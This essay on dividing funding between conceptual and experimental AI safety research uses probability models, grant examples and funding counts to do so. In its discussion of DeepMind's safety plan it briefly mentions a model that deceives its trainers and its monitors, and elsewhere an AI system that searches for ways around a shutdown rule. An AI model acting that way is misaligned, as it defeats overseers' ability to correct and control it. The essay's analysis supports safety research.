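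*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a finding that the top 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of the gains. The Pareto example with a shape of 1.2 is less skewed than that, since its top 2% hold 52% of the value.

These figures are only weak evidence about research grants. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying them even to newer products, let alone to anti-poverty programmes. They also had to guard against faulty experiments, because a few large measurement errors can look like a fat tail. Bing's engineers could measure how often users found what they were looking for, but conceptual research has no comparable measure, so a list of its most valuable results would partly reflect the opinions of whoever made the list.

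One finding from Bing seems more likely to apply to research. Engineers there learned that they were bad at predicting which ideas would work, and some of the best ideas came from unexpected places. If experts struggle to predict which small changes to a search page will work, funders should expect to find it hard to predict which new theories will.

### Many small trials or a few large ones

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* how a company should divide a limited number of users among tests of its ideas. The company should run a few large tests if the distribution of payoffs has a thin enough tail, but try more ideas if the tail is very fat, even if each test is then smaller and less accurate.

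The dividing line is a shape of 3. The reasoning assumes that the average idea is slightly harmful, so the company adopts one only if the test gives it a reason to. Quadrupling the number of users in a test halves the typical error. A test with n users can therefore reliably detect only ideas whose value is above some multiple of 1/√n. Adding up the value of all the ideas above that level gives

value of a small test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

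With a shape of 1.2, the exponent is 0.1, so a half-size test has 93% of the value of a full-size one. Two half-size tests of different ideas are therefore worth almost twice as much as one full-size test. With a shape of 5, the exponent is 2, so a half-size test has only a quarter of the value, and two are worth half as much as one full-size test. Large tests are better at detecting modest improvements, which make up little of the total value when the tail is fat.

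A typical Bing test used about 20 million users, which was more than necessary according to the 2018 draft. By the draft's estimate, Bing could run 20% more tests just by not screening out ideas beforehand, and its gains would grow almost in proportion.

The result carries over to research if a funder can learn from a small grant whether an idea is valuable and then support the best ideas further. She might pay ten theorists for a year each to try different approaches to the shutdown problem, then continue with the most promising one. There has to be time for the second stage, though. Bing could adopt a successful idea soon after testing it, whereas a theory might need years of further work, which is a serious problem if the deadline is two years away.

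A high threshold can reverse the result. Suppose the funder has ten researcher-years for projects from the capped example with a shape of 1.2, and only the best result will matter. If each project takes one researcher-year, she can complete ten, and the expected value of the best is 18. If each takes five, she can complete two, and the expected value of the best is 6.3. If each takes ten, she can complete one, worth 4.0 on average, and dividing the researcher-years among several projects would produce nothing.

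Small grants could still help in the last case if the first year of work reliably indicated what the finished project would be worth. That is plausible for some conceptual work, since an experienced theorist may recognise a good way to set up a problem before anyone has solved it. It is less plausible for a proof whose value depends on the final step. The argument for many small grants therefore depends both on how soon researchers can recognise a valuable idea and on how fat the tail is.

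### The case for hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, accepts that many of its grants will fail. In *Hits-Based Giving*, it explains that it would value a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as highly as one that would certainly prevent 500.

Much of Coefficient Giving's case is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving roughly a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided it. Coefficient Giving argues that one success on this scale could make up for many failures. It adds that foundations, unlike governments and businesses, don't have to satisfy voters or make a profit, so they can support strange ideas and wait decades for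 results. Ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal have probably already attracted other funders.

Its own successes include early support for David Baker's work on using AI to design proteins, which helped earn him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also reports disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technology that could be used against malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Most of the pandemic-preparedness funding its grantees campaigned for was never approved.

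Well-known successes show that hits happen, but not how often. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post, proposed a study of Open Philanthropy's grants to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Without such a count, a funder can't tell whether expecting one success in ten is realistic or optimistic.

The grant in the running example has much worse odds than one in ten, with about a 0.5% chance of making the difference if the minimum difficulty is 200. If the funder made 100 such grants to separate problems with independent chances of success, there would still be a 60% chance that none made the difference. For a 90% chance of at least one success, she would need about 450 grants. Those would fund 4,500 researcher-years of work, more than 20 times the amount already done on the problem in the example. Under hits-based giving, she can still make such a grant,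 but she can't expect the rest of her portfolio to make success likely.

Coefficient Giving also requires projects to have clear goals and results that people can assess. Work on the shutdown problem could meet this requirement, since theorists can list what a solution has to do. An open-ended attempt to understand agency might not, even if its best possible result would be more valuable.

### Why the best-looking grant tends to disappoint

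A funder looking for hits will choose the grants with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that she should expect those grants to do worse than she estimated, even if her estimates across all grants are right on average. Choosing the highest estimates favours grants she has overestimated as well as grants that are good.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected disappointment with 30 options at about two standard deviations of the error. Suppose a funder compares 30 grants that are each worth 0.2 points, and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15. On average, the best-looking grant will seem to be worth 0.51 points, the same as the grant in the running example.

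The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If the funder is equally uncertain about all her options, the one with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. But she will overestimate how much good it does, and might fund it when she should have saved the money. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias in the experiments that companies select for launch. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to favour safer grants.

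Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before looking at that grant. Less accurate estimates move further. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that this can change which grant she chooses, because an estimate that was smaller but more accurate may end up the largest.

Suppose grants have an average value of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that both the values and the errors in estimating them follow bell curves. The funder estimates that a theory grant is worth 1.0 point and an experimental grant 0.6 points, and the errors in these estimates have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The corrected values are 0.44 for theory and 0.54 for the experiments, so the experimental grant is the better choice despite its lower initial estimate.

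Fat tails change how large the correction should be. Azevedo and colleagues found that with data like Bing's, a company should reduce small positive estimates a lot and very large ones only a little. Typical ideas achieve so little that a modest positive result is probably luck. An extremely high result is more likely to reflect a real effect, because exceptional ideas exist and errors that large are very rare.

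This would support hits-based giving if funders' errors followed a bell curve, as Bing's do when it averages over millions of users. But a funder's estimate is often the product of several guesses, and one bad guess can make it wrong by a factor of 100. Suppose one grant in 1,000 is worth 100 units and the rest are worth 1, but the funder overestimates one grant in 100 by a factor of 100. Of the grants that seem to be worth 100, only about 9% really are, and their average value is about 10. If the funder made this mistake only once in 10,000 grants, about 91% of the apparent hits would be real.

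A funder who sees an extremely high estimate for a conceptual project should therefore ask which input makes it so high and how often guesses of that kind are badly wrong. A second estimate from someone who hasn't seen the first could also help, unless both people share a mistaken assumption.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Some people would object to relying on expected value here even if every estimate were accurate. If the possible payoff is large enough, the expected-value rule ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of it above a certain benefit for many people. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism, and many see it as a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

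The funder could instead ignore chances below some cutoff, but her choices would then depend on how she groups her decisions. With a cutoff of 1%, she would refuse the grant in the running example every time. Yet 100 such grants to separate problems would together have a 40% chance of at least one success, which she would presumably take seriously.

Avoiding fanaticism altogether is also difficult. Suppose someone is always willing to give up one hundredth of her chance of success for a prize ten times as large. Each trade looks very good. After 1,000 of them, she has about a 1-in-23,000 chance of an unimaginably large prize. To avoid this outcome, she has to refuse one of the trades, even though by her own standard it is as good as the ones she accepted.

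The cap on risk reduction stops this process early. A project worth 1 reaches the limit of 100 after two tenfold increases, and no further trade can offer a larger prize. A conceptual project with a one-in-a-billion chance of removing the whole risk is therefore worth less than one that is certain to remove a millionth of it.

But the cap limits only the share of the risk that research can remove. Someone who counts everyone who might live in the future could still consider the whole risk so important that even a tiny reduction outweighed any amount of good done elsewhere. This matters when a funder compares AI safety with causes such as malaria, but not when she compares two grants that reduce the same risk, because the importance of the risk multiplies the value of both equally. She can therefore choose between theory and experiments without deciding how much the distant future matters,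 but she still needs reasonable estimates of how much of the risk each would remove.

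## How to divide money between conceptual and other safety research

How much a theory grant reduces risk depends partly on what other research people fund. A rule for safe shutdown matters less if experimenters find another way to control AI systems, and more if their methods need such a rule to work.

If payoffs are gradual, a funder can divide a budget by moving money to wherever the next dollar does more good, until it does equal good everywhere. Suppose every doubling of experimental research removes 6% of the risk, and every doubling of conceptual research removes 2%. The benefit of one more unit of effort is then proportional to the benefit per doubling divided by the effort so far, so the best division gives experimental research three times as much effort as conceptual research. If experimental research already has 50 times as much, the next dollar does about 17 times as much good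 when spent on conceptual research, even though conceptual research achieves less per doubling.

The rule works because each line's returns fall as its effort grows. With a threshold payoff, they might not.

### One budget and two research lines

Suppose a funder has 1,000 units of effort to divide between two research lines that nobody has started. Each has a threshold payoff, and the effort needed to solve it is log-uniformly distributed between 10 and 10,000 units. Solving either would be enough. If she puts everything into one line, the chance of success is ln(1,000/10)/ln(10,000/10), or 67%.

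If she gives each line 500 units, each has a 57% chance of success. If their difficulties are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.43 × 0.43, or 19%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 81%. But the two lines might be equally difficult, for instance because both depend on the same missing idea. They would then succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds would stay at 57%.

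| Division of the budget | Either is enough, independent difficulties | Either is enough, identical difficulties | Both needed, independent difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| 900 and 100 | 77% | 65% | 22% |
| 500 and 500 | 81% | 57% | 32% |

An even split is best if the difficulties are independent, but moving just a tenth of the budget to the second line achieves most of the gain, and loses less than two points if the difficulties are identical. A funder unsure whether the difficulties are independent or identical should prefer the 900–100 split to putting everything into one line, unless she is more than 87% confident that they are identical. For the even split, the limit is 59%.

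Suppose each line is known to need 600 units. If the funder concentrates her 1,000 units on one line, it will succeed, but if she splits them evenly, both will fail. Comparing what the last dollar achieves in each line doesn't reveal this mistake, because with 500 units in each, one more unit would achieve nothing in either. If both lines must succeed, she needs 1,200 units and should look for a partner or spend the money on something else.

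This problem remains when the difficulty is uncertain, if the lowest possible difficulty is high. If difficulties are log-uniform between 600 and 10,000, putting all the money into one line of research gives an 18% chance of success, while an even split still gives no chance.

### Whether theory and experiments can replace each other

In the running example, the grant's value is 0.51 points with a minimum difficulty of 200 researcher-years and 0.18 with a minimum of 500. These figures don't include the effect of other research. Suppose experiments have a one-in-three chance of delivering everything people need from them. The table shows how much the grant would then add to the chance of making AI safe.

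| Relation between the two kinds of research | Value of the grant |
|---|---|
| Either is enough, and their chances are independent | 0.34 points |
| Both are needed, and their chances are independent | 0.17 points |
| Either is enough, but theory needs at least 500 researcher-years whenever experiments fail | 0.12 points |

If either kind of research is enough, theory matters only when experiments fail, which happens two-thirds of the time. If both are needed, theory matters only when experiments succeed. In the last row, alignment is either easy for everyone or hard for everyone, so theory is least likely to be ready when alignment is hard, which is when people need it most.

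Good experimental results lower the value of theory if theory and experiment are substitutes, and raise it if they are complements. A funder should decide which they are before responding to new results.

One reason to doubt that experiments can replace theory comes from Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). She argues that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. In the shutdown problem, that pressure comes from a machine that searches for any way to score higher, including ways that testers never thought of. A proof can cover every situation that meets its assumptions, not only those that people create for tests.

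But someone has to check that a proof's assumptions describe a real machine, so proofs and experiments are complements. This is part of the case for Resolution, a new non-profit that plans to do both. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch in June under its original name, Sequent. Resolution brings together researchers from the British institute and Timaeus, a group that applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. It hopes to prove that a training method works under certain assumptions, not that neural networks are safe, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible.

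One of its examples concerns debate, a method where AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer alone. Game theory might show that honest argument is the best strategy, but that result would be useless if training never led the systems to argue honestly. Learning theory could help explain which strategies training leads to. In another example, learning theory identifies when to intervene during training, and research on human oversight determines what behaviour to aim for.

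In both cases, Resolution hopes that incomplete results from one area will supply what another is missing, so that each becomes easier to finish. The effect could be large. Suppose that, with an even split in the two-line example, progress on each line halved the difficulty of the other. The chance of success would rise from 81% to 89% if the difficulties were independent, and from 57% to 67% if they were identical. Putting everything into one line also gives a 67% chance. The halving is an invented figure, and nobody has measured how much alignment theorists and experimenters help one another.

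Resolution also argues that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. If several companies rely on similar methods, one hidden flaw could make them all fail, as in the column for identical difficulties. Adding theoretical work is therefore useful even if it is no more likely to succeed than another experimental project, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the existing projects.

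Researchers with different approaches can exchange ideas every day if they work in the same building, whereas separate organisations that share results every six months would have only about four exchanges before a two-year deadline. But researchers who work together may also come to share assumptions, and Resolution's teams all depend on the same leadership and, for now, the same funder. To counter this, Resolution gives its research directors a lot of freedom over topics, hiring and team culture. A funder who wants independent attempts should probably still support some theorists elsewhere.

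### Bets on harder alignment or more time

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, whose fellowships and other programmes mostly support research that doesn't start from today's AI methods. He thought some of this research had a low chance of paying off, but might be critical if alignment is harder than he expects, for example, if AI systems can't take over alignment research or suddenly become far more capable in ways that defeat existing safety methods. The work could also pay off if AGI arrives later than he expects.

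Kidd thought the mix of projects at MATS, about half basic and half applied research, was better for the field as a whole than the mix at PIBBSS. But AI companies were already doing a lot of applied work, and large funders had moved away from agent foundations, so he thought the neglected research at PIBBSS was a good use of his money. He worried that PIBBSS might move towards mainstream interpretability, which would have weakened this reason for funding it.

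In a forum discussion of this argument, a sceptical reader doubted that good theory would change what companies do. The reader expected companies to use much easier methods that rely on a slow takeoff (a gradual move from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it). In the reader's view, those methods would probably work in a slow takeoff but fail in a fast one, and the theory would go unused. Theory would matter only if someone found evidence of a fast takeoff strong enough to make companies pause or change plans, or if theorists found a method that companies preferred even if they expected a slow takeoff. The reader thought both were unlikely but possibly still worth working on.

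This objection concerns adoption, which the running example leaves out. If the chance that developers would use a finished theory is only one in five, the grant's 0.51 points become 0.10. That chance depends partly on the extra expense of building a system safely, which researchers call the alignment tax. A developer might accept a shutdown rule that adds 1% to training time, but would probably adopt one that requires 100 times the computing power only if the law required it. A funder can therefore ask theorists what their best result would cost to use, although many won't know yet.

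Kidd answered that agent foundations seemed most useful if progress towards AGI stalled for a long time, or if people built AI systems that could do alignment research, banned superintelligence for a while and had those systems work on the theory. In the second case, existing theory would help people judge what the AI produced. The sceptical reader found this the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but thought people shouldn't start slow projects until they knew they had the extra time.

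A five-year ban might be too short to train theorists and work through a long sequence of steps if the field had to start from nothing. A modest programme that keeps a few experts active seems a reasonable compromise, because the field could expand from it if there were time.

Google DeepMind has made a different choice, concentrating on safety measures that fit easily into existing methods of training AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers acknowledge that some other approaches might offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. They consider it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" plan, built from measures that developers can put in place quickly whenever they become necessary.

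An anytime plan is designed to have a gradual payoff, so it delivers much of its value even if the deadline is early. It also has two lines of defence. The first is an attempt to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals, and the second is monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if the first fails. Either might be enough, but a model that deceived its trainers could also deceive its monitors, so the two may fail together more often than independent defences would.

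Shah and colleagues leave new risks from superintelligence to later research. They assume that AI will improve without large, sudden jumps relative to the effort put into it, which would let developers test their methods on each generation of models and plan only for the next few. This division of labour is reasonable for a company that has to protect the models it is about to build. But it is also evidence for an outside funder that less attention is going to the hardest cases, where advocates of conceptual research say it is most useful.

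In the 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that underlies Olah's scale of difficulty, Anthropic plans for three cases. If alignment is easy, existing methods nearly suffice. If it is of intermediate difficulty, research could determine whether alignment succeeds. If it is close to impossible, the company says it should help to show this and warn the world. Anthropic's staff are divided nearly evenly over how difficult alignment will be, which is a good reason to support more than one kind of work.

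A failed attempt can also be valuable in the very hard case. A proof that no shutdown rule can meet all the requirements would leave the shutdown problem unsolved, but it could persuade governments to restrict machines that build successors. Resolution intends to look for obstacles as well as solutions. It gives this as a reason to stay independent, because people outside a company can publicise bad news more easily. A funder who values such results should include them in the payoff. If a grant had a 0.2% chance of producing convincing evidence of an obstacle, and this were worth half as much as a solution, it would add as much value as a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of a solution.

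### How much money goes to conceptual research

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the share of safety funding that goes to conceptual work. Several partial counts suggest the share was small until 2026.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted $28 million for technical safety in 2024, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. Of this, 68% went to evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do. The remaining 32% covered theory, interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training programmes and other work, so theory's share was probably well below a third. Funding for everything except evaluations had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The categories are rough because the analysis took only a few hours and classified grants mostly by their names.

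The share looks even smaller when measured by staff. A count of safety organisations in September 2025 found about 620 people in technical work. Only eight of them (1.3%) were at active organisations whose main subject was agent foundations. Adding four theorists at the Alignment Research Center and five people at PIBBSS brings the share to 2.7%. The count missed many academics, Chinese groups and people at organisations with a broader purpose, and some of its staff numbers were guesses.

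*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) recorded events in the field, such as papers and new organisations. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of these events for 2005–2013 and 6% for 2024–2026. The first figure comes from only nine events, and the category includes forecasting and general strategy. The share also fell partly because other areas grew. Agent foundations received more money relative to its number of papers than most areas did, though searches for papers can miss older work because the name is fairly new.

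The 2024 figures are now out of date. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant almost six times as large as all of the funder's technical safety grants in 2024. Resolution's topics include agent foundations and game theory, but also experiments and the study of how neural networks learn, so most of the money may go to work that this report doesn't count as conceptual. Even a tenth of the guaranteed $108 million, though, would equal the whole $10.8 million projected for technical safety work other than evaluations in 2024.

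Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable grants, lists $324 million of grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025 and $241 million so far in 2026. If the 2026 figure includes the full grant to Resolution, that grant makes up two-thirds of it. Governments also fund some of this research. In February 2026, UK AISI announced 60 projects in the first round of the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme.

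A small share of the money doesn't prove that conceptual research is underfunded, since that share could be right if the research achieves little per doubling of funding or if its minimum difficulty is out of reach. But when the share is only 1–3%, a modest grant can noticeably increase total spending on conceptual research. Such a share also means that the field was putting nearly everything into one kind of research, which is hard to justify in the two-line example unless the funder is nearly certain how the lines are related.

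### Small grants that buy information

A funder can start with a small grant and decide later whether to give more. Even a single pilot project can be worthwhile because it changes that later decision. This reasoning doesn't depend on a few ideas being worth far more than the rest, as the earlier argument for many small trials did.

Suppose a line of theory has a 20% chance of being promising. If it is promising, a large grant would add 20 percentage points to the chance of success; if not, the grant would add nothing. Spending the same money on experiments would add 5 points for certain. The theory grant would add only 4 points on average, so without more information the funder should choose experiments.

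Now suppose a pilot project gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the line is promising. It gives a positive result 32% of the time, and half of those results are correct. After a positive result, theory is worth 10 points on average and she funds it. After a negative one, she funds experiments. Her expected gain is

0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 5 = 6.6 points

The information is therefore worth 1.6 points, before subtracting the cost of the pilot. If the pilot were right only 60% of the time, the information would be worth 0.2 points. Below about 57%, it would be worth nothing, because she would choose experiments whatever the result.

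The deadline can make even a good pilot harmful. Suppose the pilot takes two years and she holds back the large grant until it ends. If the deadline is two years away, the grant will come too late. With a 50% chance of that, her expected gain falls from 6.6 to 3.3 points, which is less than the 5 she would get by funding experiments now, assuming they would produce results before the early deadline. Holding back the money is better only if the chance of an early deadline is below 24%.

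She could spend her current budget now and use the pilot to guide a later budget. The information would then be useless at the early deadline and worth 1.6 points at the others, or 0.8 on average. A shorter pilot also helps. PIBBSS has estimated that an extra fellow costs about $20,000 for three months. Three months is probably long enough to see whether a newcomer can state a problem clearly, though not whether the resulting theory will work.

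The funder also has to decide in advance what would count as a positive result. In the running example, two more years without a solution barely change the estimate of the problem's difficulty, so whether the problem gets solved is a poor test of a pilot. A theorist working on shutdown could instead agree to produce a precise list of requirements and show which existing proposals fail them. If independent reviewers found the list confused or irrelevant to real systems, the funder would have learned something useful.

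Several funders already offer early money of this kind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes faster "Speculation Grants", typically of up to $400,000, outside its main round, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Applying for one also enters the project in the next main round. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000, but it is changing its leadership and may be slow to pay. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million in 2025, for anything from access to AI models to starting new organisations.

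Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is also staged. The first $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. These conditions test whether Resolution can use the money, without requiring its theories to be right. That may be sensible if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, because good evidence about the theories might come too late to act on. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

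Timaeus shows that a small amount of early funding can lead to much larger projects. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records that it was founded with $140,000 of seed money, and that its researchers later helped create an organisation with a grant more than 1,000 times as large. But people remember Timaeus because it succeeded, and later donors deserve some of the credit. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* concludes that small grants make much less difference when large institutions fund the same researchers. If a large funder would soon have supported them anyway, a small grant only let them start earlier, though that could still matter a great deal if the deadline is near.

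### One donor and the whole field

A small donor should give all her money to the line of research where it does the most good, even if the field as a whole should divide its money between lines. Her gift is too small to change the returns much. Suppose other people have already put 900 units into one line and 100 into another, with the same range of independent difficulties as before. A donor with ten more units would add 0.48 points by giving them all to the less-funded line, 0.30 by dividing them equally and 0.11 by giving them all to the better-funded line. Giving everything to the less-funded line also makes the field more balanced.

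Kidd's reasoning about PIBBSS follows this pattern, since he preferred a different mix for the field but gave to the part that others had neglected. The same reasoning could justify a gift to experiments if theory had become crowded. Under logarithmic returns, a grant that doubled the effort on theory would halve the value of the next dollar there. So small donors should check what large funders have done recently rather than rely on a share from 2024.

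Thresholds make it harder for a small donor to act alone. If the smaller line needs at least 600 units, her ten units are useless there unless others add another 490, whereas in the larger line they would add 0.16 points. She could promise the money on condition that enough other donors join, or give it to a fund that can pay for the whole project. Kidd gave PIBBSS the minimum its project needed to go ahead, which also gave other donors time to consider it.

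A large funder has to consider the whole division of money, because its grants change the returns for everyone else. It also has to ask whether more money will produce more research. Resolution admits that the field lacks experienced researchers to help found new organisations, and that it may recruit people others need. If a $10 million grant moves ten theorists from one organisation to another, the total in the running example doesn't rise unless the theorists work better together or with better tools.

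Large funders can also run short of people to assess projects. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of staff able to do this work had limited its grantmaking, but also that surprisingly few excellent projects were ready for funding. A small donor who knows a good theorist may therefore find an opportunity that a large funder has missed, but she has to be able to recognise it. Kidd said he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and relied on the judgement of people at PIBBSS.
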